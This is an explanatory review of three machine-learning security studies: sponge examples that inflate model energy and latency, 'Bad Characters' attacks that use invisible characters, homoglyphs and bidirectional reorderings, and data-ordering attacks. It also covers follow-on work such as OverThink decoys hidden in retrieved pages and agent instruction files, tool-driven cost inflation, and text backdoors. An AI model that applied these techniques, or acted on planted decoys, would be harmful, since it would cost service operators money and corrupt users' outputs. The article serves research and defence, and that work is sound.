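# Sponge examples, invisible text changes and data-ordering attacks: three studies by the CleverHans Lab and Ross Anderson's group

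## The research groups and the parts of machine learning they attacked

Machine-learning security is the study of how someone can deliberately make a trained model fail or spoil its training. In much of the early work, an attacker changed an image slightly so that a classifier mislabelled it. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers in Toronto and Cambridge published three other kinds of attack. Sponge examples are inputs that make a model use far more time and energy than usual. The "Bad Characters" attacks change a text's encoding without changing how it looks on screen. Data-ordering attacks spoil or steer training using only genuine data, by controlling which items reach the model and when.

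*Sponge Examples*, by Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021), appeared at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021, about a year after the first draft. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Bad Characters*, by Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Ilia Shumailov, Nicolas Papernot and Ross Anderson co-wrote all three papers.

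Papernot is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and leads the CleverHans Lab there and at the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research institute. CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) also lists Papernot as co-director of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Anderson was professor of security engineering at Cambridge, wrote a standard textbook on the subject and helped found security economics, the study of how incentives make systems secure or insecure. From 2021 he split his time between Cambridge and Edinburgh. He died on 28 March 2024, aged 67 (Beresford, 2024). Shumailov connects the two groups, appearing on Anderson's list of former doctoral students and as a postdoctoral fellow on the CleverHans Lab's list. By late 2025 Shumailov was building a company to secure AI systems. Nicholas Boucher, first author of "Bad Characters", wrote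 a doctoral thesis under Anderson, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), and worked for Microsoft during the doctorate, according to a Cambridge Computer Laboratory profile.

### Security properties and the attacks known by 2020

Security engineers divide what a system has to protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot learn the system's secrets, integrity means that nobody can corrupt its data or outputs, and availability means that users get timely and reliable access. All three apply to machine learning. For instance, an attacker breaches confidentiality by working out from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

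Boucher defines the other two goals precisely for a model that processes text. Let f(x) be the model's output for a text x, and let p(x) be that text after the attacker alters it. An integrity attack succeeds if f(p(x)) ≠ f(x). In the targeted version, the attacker wants a particular output t, and the attack succeeds if f(p(x)) = t. An availability attack succeeds if time(f(p(x))) > time(f(x)), where "time" is how long the model takes to produce its output.

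The boundary between availability and integrity attacks is less clear during training. In the data-ordering paper, Shumailov and colleagues call anything that makes training take longer an "availability attack" and classify a lasting loss of accuracy under integrity. They acknowledge that other definitions would count a model that never reaches its proper accuracy as unavailable. The choice affects only the label, but it matters when comparing the papers.

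By 2020 researchers had focused mostly on integrity, and the best-known integrity attack was the adversarial example, an input with a small change that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups discovered these at about the same time. Attackers usually find the change with calculus. A model's error on an image varies smoothly with the brightness of each pixel, so an attacker who knows the model can compute which tiny changes raise the error fastest.

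Text is hard to change in this way, because a letter can't be altered by one per cent. Earlier attacks on language models used misspellings, synonyms or whole paraphrases. Boucher points out that people can often notice these substitutions, because a misspelling looks out of place and a paraphrase may change the original meaning.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model fails on chosen inputs. Xinyun Chen and colleagues showed in 2017 that manipulating the labels of around 50 training samples could be enough. In the same year, Tianyu Gu and colleagues described BadNets, in which the attacker adds a visual pattern to some training images and gives them a chosen label. The model learns to associate the two, so the attacker can later produce that label by showing the pattern. This is called a backdoor, and the pattern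 is its trigger. Ali Shafahi and colleagues later carried out a poisoning attack with every label correct, though they still had to alter the images. According to Shumailov and colleagues, researchers commonly believed that poisoning a neural network required maliciously changing the data or the labels.

Availability had received much less study. There were already known ways to flood a network service with requests, drain a phone's battery or overload a data centre's power supply. But when Shumailov and colleagues wrote the sponge paper, the draft guidance on adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, mentioned availability without giving an example of an attack on it. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledged that poisoning can sometimes count as an availability attack, and cited earlier work against industrial control systems. Their claim to novelty is therefore fairly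 narrow and concerns attacks on the time and energy that a trained model uses.

### One sentence through a translation model

Two of the three attacks depend on what happens to a text after someone types it and before the model answers. For example, a user might ask a model to translate one of Boucher's example sentences, "The technology is there to do it.", into French.

On the screen the sentence has 33 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. The computer stores each character as a number called a code point, such as 84 for capital T, 104 for h and 101 for e. Nearly all modern software takes these numbers from Unicode, a standard that covered 143,859 characters in 154 scripts in the version Boucher describes. Unicode also includes control characters, some of which are invisible and change the order or layout of the text around them. An encoding such as UTF-8 stores each code point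 as one to four bytes. To display the sentence, a program turns the bytes back into code points, looks up the characters, applies any control characters and draws the shapes from the font.

The translation model normally works on the stored characters without drawing them. A tokeniser first separates the punctuation, which leaves seven words and a full stop. The next stage looks these pieces up in a fixed dictionary. No practical dictionary can hold every word, so modern systems also store common fragments and assemble rare words from them. The resulting units are called tokens. A common word such as "there" will probably be one token, while a rare word becomes several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which has 16 letters and which common English dictionaries split into four tokens (ath, az, agor, aphobia). An ordinary typo that changes the last "o" to a "p"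 leaves the word at 16 letters but raises the count to seven tokens.

When a piece of text matches nothing in the dictionary, the software replaces it with an unknown token. This placeholder is the same whatever it stands for, so the model loses the original characters. Some translation programs copy the unknown word from the input into the output, which may help a human reader but not the model.

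Each token then becomes an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has learned about that token. An encoder converts the embeddings of the whole sentence into an intermediate form, and a decoder produces the French from it one token at a time. At each step, the decoder uses all the input tokens and the output so far to choose the next token. It stops only when it produces a token that marks the end of the sentence. If every word of "La technologie est là pour le faire." is a single token, the decoder has to run nine times, once for each of the seven words, once for the full stop and once for the end marker.

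People who run such systems tend to assume that inputs of the same size take about the same amount of computation. Shumailov and colleagues note that companies selling machine learning over the internet can charge by the query because they have carefully modelled the average efficiency of their hardware. Pricing by the average is reasonable when customers send ordinary text. But inputs with the same number of characters can differ in how many tokens they contain and how many times the decoder runs, and sponge examples exploit these differences.

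"Bad Characters" attacks a different assumption, that the model processes the same text a person sees. The model receives code points rather than the shapes on the screen. In most fonts the Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look alike, but they are code points 97 and 1072, so to the tokeniser they are as different as "a" and "q".

### One step of training

A data-ordering attacker interferes during training, before there is a finished model to query. Training adjusts a model's parameters, usually written θ, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A loss function L measures how wrong the model is on a given piece of data. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the loss fastest, so training moves θ the opposite way.

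Computing the gradient over a large dataset for every small move would take too long. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small sample instead, called a batch. The program averages the loss over the batch, computes the gradient of that average and updates the parameters:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇Lₖ(θₖ)

Here k counts the updates, Lₖ is the average loss on batch k, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. An epoch is one pass through all the training data. With N batches of B items each, an epoch covers N × B items and includes N updates.

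Suppose the model has a single parameter θ that starts at 0, the data are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)², whose gradient is θ − x. The first batch contains 2 and 4. The losses are 2 and 8, which average 5, and the gradients are −2 and −4, which average −3, so the update moves θ from 0 to 0.3. The second batch contains 6 and 8 and has an average gradient of −6.7 at the new θ, so the epoch ends with θ at 0.97.

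At the starting point, θ = 0, the gradient over all four numbers is −5. The first batch gives −3 and the second −7, so neither is right by itself, but their average is exactly −5. This is the justification for using batches. If every batch is equally likely to come next, then the expected batch gradient equals the gradient over the full dataset:

E[∇Lᵢ(θ)] = (1/N) Σ ∇Lᵢ(θ) = ∇L(θ)

The equation depends on uniform random sampling. Shumailov and colleagues observe that SGD assumes such sampling but that engineers rarely test or enforce it in practice. Large datasets may sit on separate disks or on a whole distribution network, and many machines may share the training, so the data passes through a lot of software before it reaches the update rule. Order matters even in the toy case, where swapping the two batches leaves θ at 0.93 instead of 0.97. Data-ordering attacks enlarge such differences.

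### What the attacker can see, and how to search without seeing much

A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters and can compute its losses and gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks the access needed to do this, though the term covers rather different situations in the three papers.

In the sponge paper, Shumailov and colleagues let an interactive black-box attacker query the target without limit and measure the time or energy each response takes. They also consider a blind attacker, who can't measure anything and has to send inputs that worked against another model. For "Bad Characters", Boucher assumes an attacker who can see the model's output but nothing inside it, like any customer of a commercial translation service. In the data-ordering paper, "black-box" means that the attacker can't see the target model and has no prior knowledge of the dataset. This attacker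 still has considerable control, because it handles every batch on its way to the model. To do this, it must have placed code in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the training software.

An attacker who lacks knowledge of the target model can train a surrogate to stand in for it. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers they could not inspect by building adversarial examples against a surrogate and relying on many of them also fooling the target. The data-ordering attacker trains a surrogate on the same batches that go to the target and uses the surrogate's losses to estimate the target's. The surrogate can perform worse than the target, as long as its losses are close enough to the target's to guide the attack.

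In the black-box setting, the other two attacks mainly use evolutionary search, which requires only a way to score candidate inputs. Shumailov and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that starts with a pool of random sentences, runs each one through the model and records the energy or time it took. The top 10% become parents. To make a new candidate, the program joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, sometimes swaps the two parts, and then changes some words at random. In their example, "availability" and "exploitation" are combined into "avail tation", which is then mutated into "avail nation". The program runs the new candidates through the model and repeats the cycle.

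Boucher and colleagues use a related method, differential evolution. Each candidate is a list of numbers that encodes which hidden changes to make to a text and where to put them. To vary a candidate, the program picks three others, a, b and c, and replaces some of the candidate's numbers with the corresponding values of a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed weight between 0 and 2. The new version replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. The search takes big steps when the candidates are far apart, because the differences b − c are large, and smaller steps as the candidates converge.

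Neither method guarantees the best possible input, because there are far too many possible texts to test them all, but an attacker only needs an input that works. Scoring each input requires running the target model, so a service that limits a customer's queries also limits how many inputs the attacker can test.

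## Inputs that make a model slow and expensive

A model can use very different amounts of time and energy on two inputs of the same size. In the sponge paper, Shumailov and colleagues call the difference between the average and worst cases for a fixed input size the "energy gap". Sponge examples are inputs that push the model towards the worst case.

The energy a chip uses is its power multiplied by the running time t:

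E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t

Static power is what the circuits draw when idle. Dynamic power comes from switching them on and off, and equals α × C × V² × f, where α is the share of the circuit that is active, C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. An attacker who can only send inputs can't directly control the voltage or the clock, but can choose inputs that increase the model's running time t or keep more of the chip busy, which raises α.

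### Where the extra work comes from

Language models run longer when a text has more tokens. A typing error raised "Athazagoraphobia" from 4 tokens to 7. Shumailov and colleagues also give the string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", which has 16 characters like the original word but takes 16 tokens, because the slashes leave no familiar fragments to match in the tokenizer's dictionary.

The number of output tokens matters too. Each run of the decoder uses all the input tokens and produces one output token, so the work grows roughly with the number of input tokens times the number of output tokens. If 4 input tokens produce 4 output tokens, the work is 16 units. With 16 tokens on each side, it is 256 units, or 16 times as much for the same number of characters. If the odd input also makes the model produce 200 tokens before an end marker, the work is 3,200 units, or 200 times the original.

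The other source of the gap is activation sparsity, the share of values inside the network that are zero. Many networks, especially those for images, use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which turns every negative value into zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications and compress the zeros in memory. The memory savings matter most. Shumailov and colleagues assume that, in their simulated chip, fetching one number from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules and a multiplication takes 3.7.

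An input that produces fewer zeros cancels some of these savings, but an attacker can at most make the chip carry out every operation in the network. The work of producing a translation has no such limit unless the operator caps the translation's length.

### Searching for expensive inputs

For text, Shumailov and colleagues used the evolutionary search described above. In the white-box version, they estimated each candidate's energy cost from the number of operations in the network instead of measuring it. In the black-box version, energy was a steadier measure than time, which depends more on the current state of the hardware. Most searches kept 1,000 candidates and ran for 1,000 rounds, although the scores usually levelled off within 100 rounds.

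The search found the weakness in tokenisation without any hints and began inserting backslashes that broke words apart. Joining two parents could put two ordinary characters side by side, which wasted a chance to create another token, so the program sometimes swaps the two halves.

For images, a white-box attacker can use gradients. Shumailov and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to find an image that minimises

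−Σ ‖a_l‖₂

where a_l is the list of activations in layer l and ‖a_l‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Because of the minus sign, minimising the expression makes the activations as large as possible. This is only a rough stand-in for energy use. A layer with activations (3, 0, 0, 0) scores 3, while (1, 1, 1, 1) scores only 2, even though it gives the chip four times as many non-zero values to process. They didn't use this method on text, where tokens cannot change by small amounts.

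### What the experiments measured

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models on an ordinary processor, a graphics processor (GPU) and the simulated chip. The table gives some of the white-box results for GPU energy, as multiples of the energy used for natural text of the same length. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In WSC, it identifies what a pronoun refers to. The WMT tasks are translation.

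| Task | Characters | Random strings | Sponge examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 15 | 1.06× | 1.11× |
| CoLA | 50 | 1.86× | 2.06× |
| WSC | 50 | 13.50× | 26.64× |
| WMT14/16 English–French | 15 | 2.72× | 4.32× |
| WMT14/16 English–German | 15 | 1.55× | 27.84× |
| WMT18 English–German | 15 | 1.36× | 30.81× |
| WMT19 English–Russian | 15 | 2.76× | 26.43× |

The paper's headline factor of about 30 therefore describes the worst cases. An older abstract gives a range of 10 to 200, which is not in the final paper. On the short CoLA task, sponge examples used 11% more energy than natural text and took no longer to process.

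Random strings are an important baseline because anyone can produce them without a search. On WSC, they took about half as much energy to process as sponge examples, and on English–French translation they took more than half. The search made a much bigger difference for English–German, where random strings took 1.55 times as much energy as natural text and sponge examples took nearly 28 times as much.

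A blind attacker, who has to reuse sponge examples found on another model, did far worse. Examples built for one English–German translator increased that model's time and energy use by factors of 26 to 43, depending on the hardware. On three other translators, the factors were only about 1.6 to 3.3. Random strings gave similar factors on similar models, so a blind attacker may gain little from using sponge examples, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments had different baselines.

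The effect on image classifiers was much smaller. These models usually rescale every image to a fixed size and perform a fixed sequence of operations, so an attacker can raise energy use only by reducing the number of zeros in the computation. On the simulated chip, sponge images used 1–3% more energy than natural images. For ResNet-18, a common classifier, natural images already used 87% of the energy that the chip would need without any savings from zeros, so even a perfect attack could add only about 15%. Random images used less energy than natural ones, whereas random text used more than natural text.

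Such small differences in energy use are hard to detect on real hardware, which changes speed as it heats up. On a CPU, sponge images made MobileNet, a small classifier designed for phones, use 1.5% more energy. Establishing this difference took 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image. The GPU readings varied too much to give a reliable figure.

### The attack on Azure Translator

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft Azure Translator, a commercial service whose model they could not inspect. They limited each input to 50 characters, although the service accepted 10,000, and scored candidate inputs by response time. In each of four successive runs, with 500 candidates and 50 rounds per run, they found inputs that took far longer than usual. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average, while sponge examples took up to 6 seconds.

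This is the source of the paper's claim of a 6,000-fold slowdown. The figure compares the slowest responses with an average one, so it is not typical of sponge examples. Some translations were thousands of characters long, which suggests that long outputs caused much of the delay. The researchers could not measure Azure's energy use, but inferred from their other experiments that it had also risen by a factor in the thousands.

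Response times rose and fell during the runs, which had not happened on the researchers' own machines. They suspected that Azure was caching translations, which would make responses to repeated inputs almost immediate and force the search to keep finding new ones. They sent about 200,000 queries in total, one at a time and at night, and told Microsoft about the problem. They then worked with Microsoft to add sponge examples to the US non-profit MITRE's framework of attacks on AI systems.

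All these experiments processed one input at a time. A busy service handles many customers' requests together, so the results don't show how much one attacker would delay everyone else. A limit on queries would have slowed the search for sponge examples, but Shumailov and colleagues are right that it would not be a complete defence. An attacker who already has sponge examples can make each query use more time and energy without sending more queries.

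### Cutting off expensive inputs

They propose measuring the time or energy that natural inputs take, setting a threshold and returning an error whenever an input exceeds it. This would stop the worst attacks in the table. If an operator set the threshold at five times the average for natural text, the model would reject the English–German sponge examples, at 28 times the average, but accept the English–French ones, at 4.3 times. An attacker could still make every query take nearly five times the average.

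A lower threshold would save more energy but refuse more legitimate users. Shumailov and colleagues compare a model reading unfamiliar words to a person looking up the technical terms in an email from an academic in another field. Such academics would be among the first users refused, along with people who make many typing errors or write in a language the dictionary covers poorly. The paper doesn't measure how many of these users a given threshold would refuse. A threshold in seconds or joules is also hard to set because energy and latency differed by up to a factor of 10 between two similar servers in some black-box experiments.

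A cut-off is often enough to protect a phone's battery or a company's computing budget. It isn't enough for a self-driving car, because an error message doesn't tell the car what is on the road. Shumailov and colleagues argue that engineers should design such systems for the worst-case running time and give them a fallback. They mention draft safety standards under which a confused car would slow to a stop in its lane and alert the driver.

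### Poisoned models and plain images

Sponge examples require the attacker to keep sending inputs. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, removed this requirement by attacking an image classifier during training, so that it uses more energy on everyone's ordinary images. They assume that the victim has outsourced the training, or shares it among many participants, and that the attacker controls some of the parameter updates. In those updates, the attacker minimises

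L − λE

where L is the usual loss, E estimates the number of non-zero activations and λ sets the strength of the attack. Keeping L in the formula preserves the model's accuracy, so the victim has less reason to suspect anything.

To estimate E, Cinà and colleagues add up φ²/(φ² + σ) over all the activations φ, where σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 contributes nothing, 0.1 contributes 0.99 and 1 contributes 0.9999. Training therefore raises the estimate mainly by making zero activations slightly positive, since enlarging positive ones adds almost nothing. When they tried the original sponge objective, which rewards larger activations, energy use mostly stayed the same or fell.

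Their own objective worked best on a large classifier, VGG16, trained on photographs of celebrities. Energy use on the simulated chip rose by a factor of 1.57, which almost eliminated the savings from sparsity, while accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Controlling 5% of the updates worked about as well as controlling 15%. The victim can repair the model by training it further with the sign of λ reversed, but someone who outsourced the training to save money may not be able to afford the extra training.

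*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) examines why the original sponge images work and finds that they consist mostly of flat areas of similar colour. The early layers of a classifier respond to patterns such as edges. A flat image has few of these, so the layers' outputs cluster around zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts the values, more often upwards than downwards in the models studied. A small upward shift can make a whole tight cluster positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The values from a detailed image are more spread out, so many stay negative and ReLU sets them to zero. This also explains why random noise, which has no flat areas, takes so little computation to process.

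An attacker therefore doesn't need a search algorithm to find sponge images. Müller and Quiring generated nearly uniform images and picked out the photographs in an existing dataset that required the most computation. On ResNet-18, 59% of the activations after ReLU were non-zero for natural images, 67% for the original sponge images and 71% for the nearly uniform ones. The original methods did better on some other networks, but they took 23 to 136 minutes per image, while the simpler methods took 8 seconds or less. An ordinary photograph with a lot of sky or water is also hard to recognise as an attack.

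The practical threat to image classifiers still looks small. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and tests several of these methods on two classifiers and two datasets. On one pairing of classifier and dataset, images made with L-BFGS used less energy than clean ones, averaging 48.1 millijoules against 50.9. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's sensitivity to its starting point. Nearly uniform images raised energy use by at most about 3%.

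Sponge poisoning also had a much weaker effect in their tests. It raised the energy use of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, by less than 1%, whereas Cinà and colleagues had reported 12–23% for the same model and dataset. The two studies' clean models already benefited from sparsity to considerably different degrees, so the studies probably trained or measured them differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the larger figures are best treated as results the attack can achieve under favourable conditions.

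The survey also covers many attacks on other shortcuts that save computation. Some classifiers stop early when they are confident, and an attacker can keep them uncertain so that they run to the end. Object detectors discard overlapping candidates, and an attacker can flood them with candidates that won't be discarded. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found only one defence proposed specifically for energy-latency attacks, with evidence that it works against just one of them. Research on activations also continues in spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through pulses, as in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026).

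### Reasoning models and agents

Variable output length has become a much bigger weakness since 2021. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer, and the number of steps depends on the problem. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploit this in *OverThink* by hiding a decoy problem in a web page or document that an application retrieves. The model works through the decoy before giving the user a normal answer, and someone else pays for the extra tokens. The attacker never has to contact the service.

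The decoys made OpenAI's o1 use 13 times as many reasoning tokens on questions from the FreshQA dataset and 46 times as many on questions from SQuAD. The total rose from about 570 to 7,150 tokens on FreshQA and from 160 to 7,440 on SQuAD. The decoys added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, and the multiples differ mainly because o1 used fewer tokens on SQuAD to begin with. Accuracy did not fall on either dataset. On a third dataset, MuSR, the largest increase was 12-fold, but DeepSeek-R1's token use barely changed on one of the MuSR tasks.

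Models can use more reasoning tokens on a problem that people find easier. Across three models, a Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923.

Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 1,700 reasoning tokens, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900. Kumar and colleagues also tested coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. Decoys in the agents' instruction files multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode, and the finished programs still passed all their tests.

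Three commercial and open-source filters for malicious prompts failed to flag the decoys. Having another model paraphrase the retrieved text cut reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, which the attacker can't alter. This is a version of the 2021 cut-off and has the same drawback for users whose simple-looking question needs a lot of reasoning.

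A limit on the length of each response is less useful when an agent can make many of them. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool that draws an agent into a long series of calls. Each response stays within its limit and the agent completes the task correctly, but the total cost multiplies. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a defence for such agents and tests it against bloated tool outputs, a growing conversation history and false error messages that prompt the agent to try again. Delay can matter more than cost when the agent controls a machine. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, as the sponge paper did, to find text that slows down a robot when the text appears in its camera's view.

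Security bodies now treat resource exhaustion as a standard risk. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, includes energy-latency attacks, according to a summary by the security company Adversa AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a broader category, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. It covers any application that lets users run a language model excessively and without control, whether the result is an outage, a large bill or a stolen copy of the model. An operator can therefore have this problem even if each query uses few resources.

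## Text that looks unchanged to a person but not to a model

Most sponge examples look odd to readers. The "Bad Characters" attacks change only the code points that the computer stores, not the text it displays. Many different sequences of code points can look the same on screen. For example, Boucher and colleagues print the string "123" followed by 97 invisible characters, and the title of their paper contains another 1,000.

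"Bad Characters" calls a change imperceptible if software that follows the standard displays the text exactly as before, or if the average reader wouldn't notice the difference in a common font. It studies four kinds of change.

### Four ways to change the encoding

Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen. The reader sees the original sentence, but the model receives an extra character, which often becomes an unknown token. If the character is inside a word, it can also split the word into shorter ones. The attack fails if the tokeniser discards the character, and a reader may notice the character if the font displays it.

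Homoglyphs are different characters with the same or nearly the same shape. In 2021, Google Translate correctly turned the English input "paypal" into "PayPal" in Russian. When Boucher and colleagues replaced the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", the output became "папа", which means "father". The reader still sees "paypal", but the stored word mixes two alphabets and no longer matches the dictionary entry for the company's name. The model processes it as an unknown token or as rare fragments that it learned little about. How closely homoglyphs match depends on the font, and a careful reader may notice a poor match.

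Reorderings exploit Unicode's rules for mixing scripts that run in different directions. Its Bidirectional Algorithm sets the display order when right-to-left scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew appear next to English, and control characters can override that order. An attacker can store "Send money to account", then an override character, then the digits 4321. The screen shows account 1234, but the translation model receives 4321, and its French output named that account. An attacker can nest overrides to store a string of n characters in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways that look the same, or eight ways for "1234". Programs handle some control sequences differently, so a reordering that is invisible in one may be visible in another.

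Deletions add a character followed by a backspace. A program that applies the backspace displays neither, while the model receives both. This is the least practical of the four techniques because most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker usually has to send the stored characters straight to the model. *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023), a later study of search engines, also found that deletions leave visible traces in most web browsers.

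### Objectives, budget and search

The attacker can pursue three objectives. An untargeted attack searches for the output that differs most from the original, measured by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A targeted attack searches for an output as close as possible to one the attacker has chosen. An availability attack searches for the longest running time. For classifiers, the search can use the probability the model assigns to each label.

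The budget is the number of injections allowed, from 0 to 5 in the main experiments. One injection is one invisible character, one homoglyph, one character followed by a backspace, or one swap of neighbouring characters. Each swap takes ten control characters, so five swaps add 50 characters to the input, while five homoglyphs add none.

Boucher and colleagues ran differential evolution with 32 candidates for at most 10 iterations, scoring up to about 350 versions of each text. Attacking one sentence took an average of 432 seconds for translation and 51 seconds for textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They regard their results as a lower bound because a longer search might have found stronger attacks.

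### What the experiments measured

The experiments covered five tasks: translation, toxicity detection, textual entailment, named-entity recognition (labelling names as people, places and so on) and sentiment analysis. Five of the models were open-source and three were commercial services from Google and Microsoft. Every model was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change.

The study measured translation quality with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a human translation, and it penalises output that is too short. Because it compares wording, a good paraphrase can score badly, but the scores in this example reflect real failures. The input is "And I think about my father." and the human translation is "Et je pense à mon père."

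| Invisible characters | BLEU | French output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Correct |
| 1 | 19.3 | Something about "un bout de course" for my father |
| 2 | 12.4 | A worry about "ma masse adipeuse" (my body fat) |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another's |
| 4 | 1.9 | "parent" repeated many times |
| 5 | 0.9 | "Et" repeated many times |

The first injection splits "about" into "a" and "bout", a French word for "end", and the second splits "father" into "fat" and "her". Across 500 sentences, all four kinds of change lowered the open-source translator's average BLEU score, and allowing more changes per sentence lowered it further.

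The sponge variant targeted the same translator and at least doubled its running time. Reorderings slowed it most, though some of the delay probably came from the extra control characters. The slowdown was smaller than in the original sponge paper, but here the text still looks normal.

The targeted attacks succeeded in up to 80.0% of attempts on textual entailment, 90.2% on named entities and 79.2% on sentiment. These figures overstate the attacks' effect, because some attempts succeed without an attack. The entailment experiment aimed for each of the three possible answers in turn, including the correct one, so about 33% of attempts succeeded with a budget of zero. If those all still succeeded, the attack changed the answer in about 70% of the remaining cases. For named entities, Boucher and colleagues counted a success if any token in the output received the target label, so a sentence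 that already mentions a place would count as a success for "location".

An attacker who saw only the model's chosen label did almost as well on entailment (79.6%) as one who saw the probabilities, so hiding a model's confidence scores offers little protection.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the open-source models: the toxicity classifier, the named-entity model and the sentiment model. Boucher and colleagues think the tokenisers probably ignored the characters. The other three kinds of change reduced the toxicity classifier's performance by up to 75%.

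The commercial tests were much smaller. They used 20 sentences for each of the two translation services, with only 3 iterations of search, and 50 sentences for Google's toxicity classifier. This is enough to show that the services were vulnerable, but not to estimate how vulnerable they were. Inputs built against Google's translator also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa.

With a budget of ten, the attacks on entailment were about as effective as five earlier methods that change the text visibly. Their advantage is that a person checking the text cannot see the changes.

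Other researchers have since reused the method. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applies it to a fact-checking model. The search often altered names and main verbs, the words that mattered most to the claim. TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for testing language models, includes the method as a ready-made attack. *DetectRL-X* (2026) uses homoglyphs and zero-width characters to test the robustness of detectors of machine-written text.

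### How much was new

Boucher and colleagues claim too much when they describe their attacks as the first on modern language models that are imperceptible and preserve meaning. Two months before their first draft, Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, had inserted zero-width characters into hateful tweets and sent them to 12 commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Eleven were vulnerable, eight of them strongly. In one case, Google Translate translated "I wanna kill you" into Italian as "I love you". Pajola and Conti claimed to be the first to study these characters in adversarial machine learning, but noted that criminals had already used them in 2018 to get phishing links past Microsoft's email filters.

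Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, used the same characters to trigger backdoors in text models. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on three datasets. They revised the paper in October 2021, so they may have added the invisible triggers after 2020. The attack requires control over training data, whereas "Bad Characters" works on a model that someone else has trained normally.

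Homoglyphs had a precedent too. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) credits Wolff and Wolff with using them in 2020 against detectors of machine-written text. In the 2026 paper's own test, replacing 20% of the characters cut one detector's success from 100% to 59%, and replacing more made no further difference.

The reorderings and deletions in "Bad Characters" are still new, as is its single search method for all four kinds of change, three objectives and many tasks. The two groups later worked together on the search-engine study.

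### Cleaning the text

Deleting invisible characters before the text reaches the model stops attacks that use them, but deleting the control characters used in the other two attacks makes their changes to the text permanent. If a program strips the override from the bank example, the digits are still stored as 4321. If it strips a backspace, the unwanted character before it remains. The program has to apply these controls instead, by putting the characters in the order they appear on screen and carrying out the deletions.

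Both methods can damage legitimate text. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to stop the letters of some prefixes and endings from joining up with the rest of the word. Several Indian scripts use joiners to choose between letter forms, and many emoji are sequences held together by joiners. Resolving display order can damage Hebrew, which is stored in reading order, because a program that rearranged it into left-to-right screen order would give the model every word backwards. A multilingual service therefore needs rules that depend on the script and on whether the text contains explicit overrides. Boucher and colleagues suggest adding invisible characters to the model's dictionary where an application can't discard them, but Boucher later warned that even characters in the dictionary can confuse a model if they were rare in its training data.

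Homoglyphs are harder to clean up because there are so many. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, publishes lists of lookalikes, and a program can map each one to its most common form. Boucher adds that people often mix languages within a sentence but rarely mix alphabets within a word, so a program can find a word's main alphabet and convert the stray letters to it, which would repair "paypal". This does not help when the lookalikes belong to the same alphabet, as in July 2000, when scammers registered a copy of PayPal's address with a capital "I" in place of the final "l".

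### Reading the text from an image

A more general defence is to draw the text as an image, read it back with optical character recognition (OCR) and give the result to the model. Boucher and colleagues tested this on the 500 translation examples they had made for each kind of change. The defence stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the translator's baseline BLEU by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misreads ordinary text.

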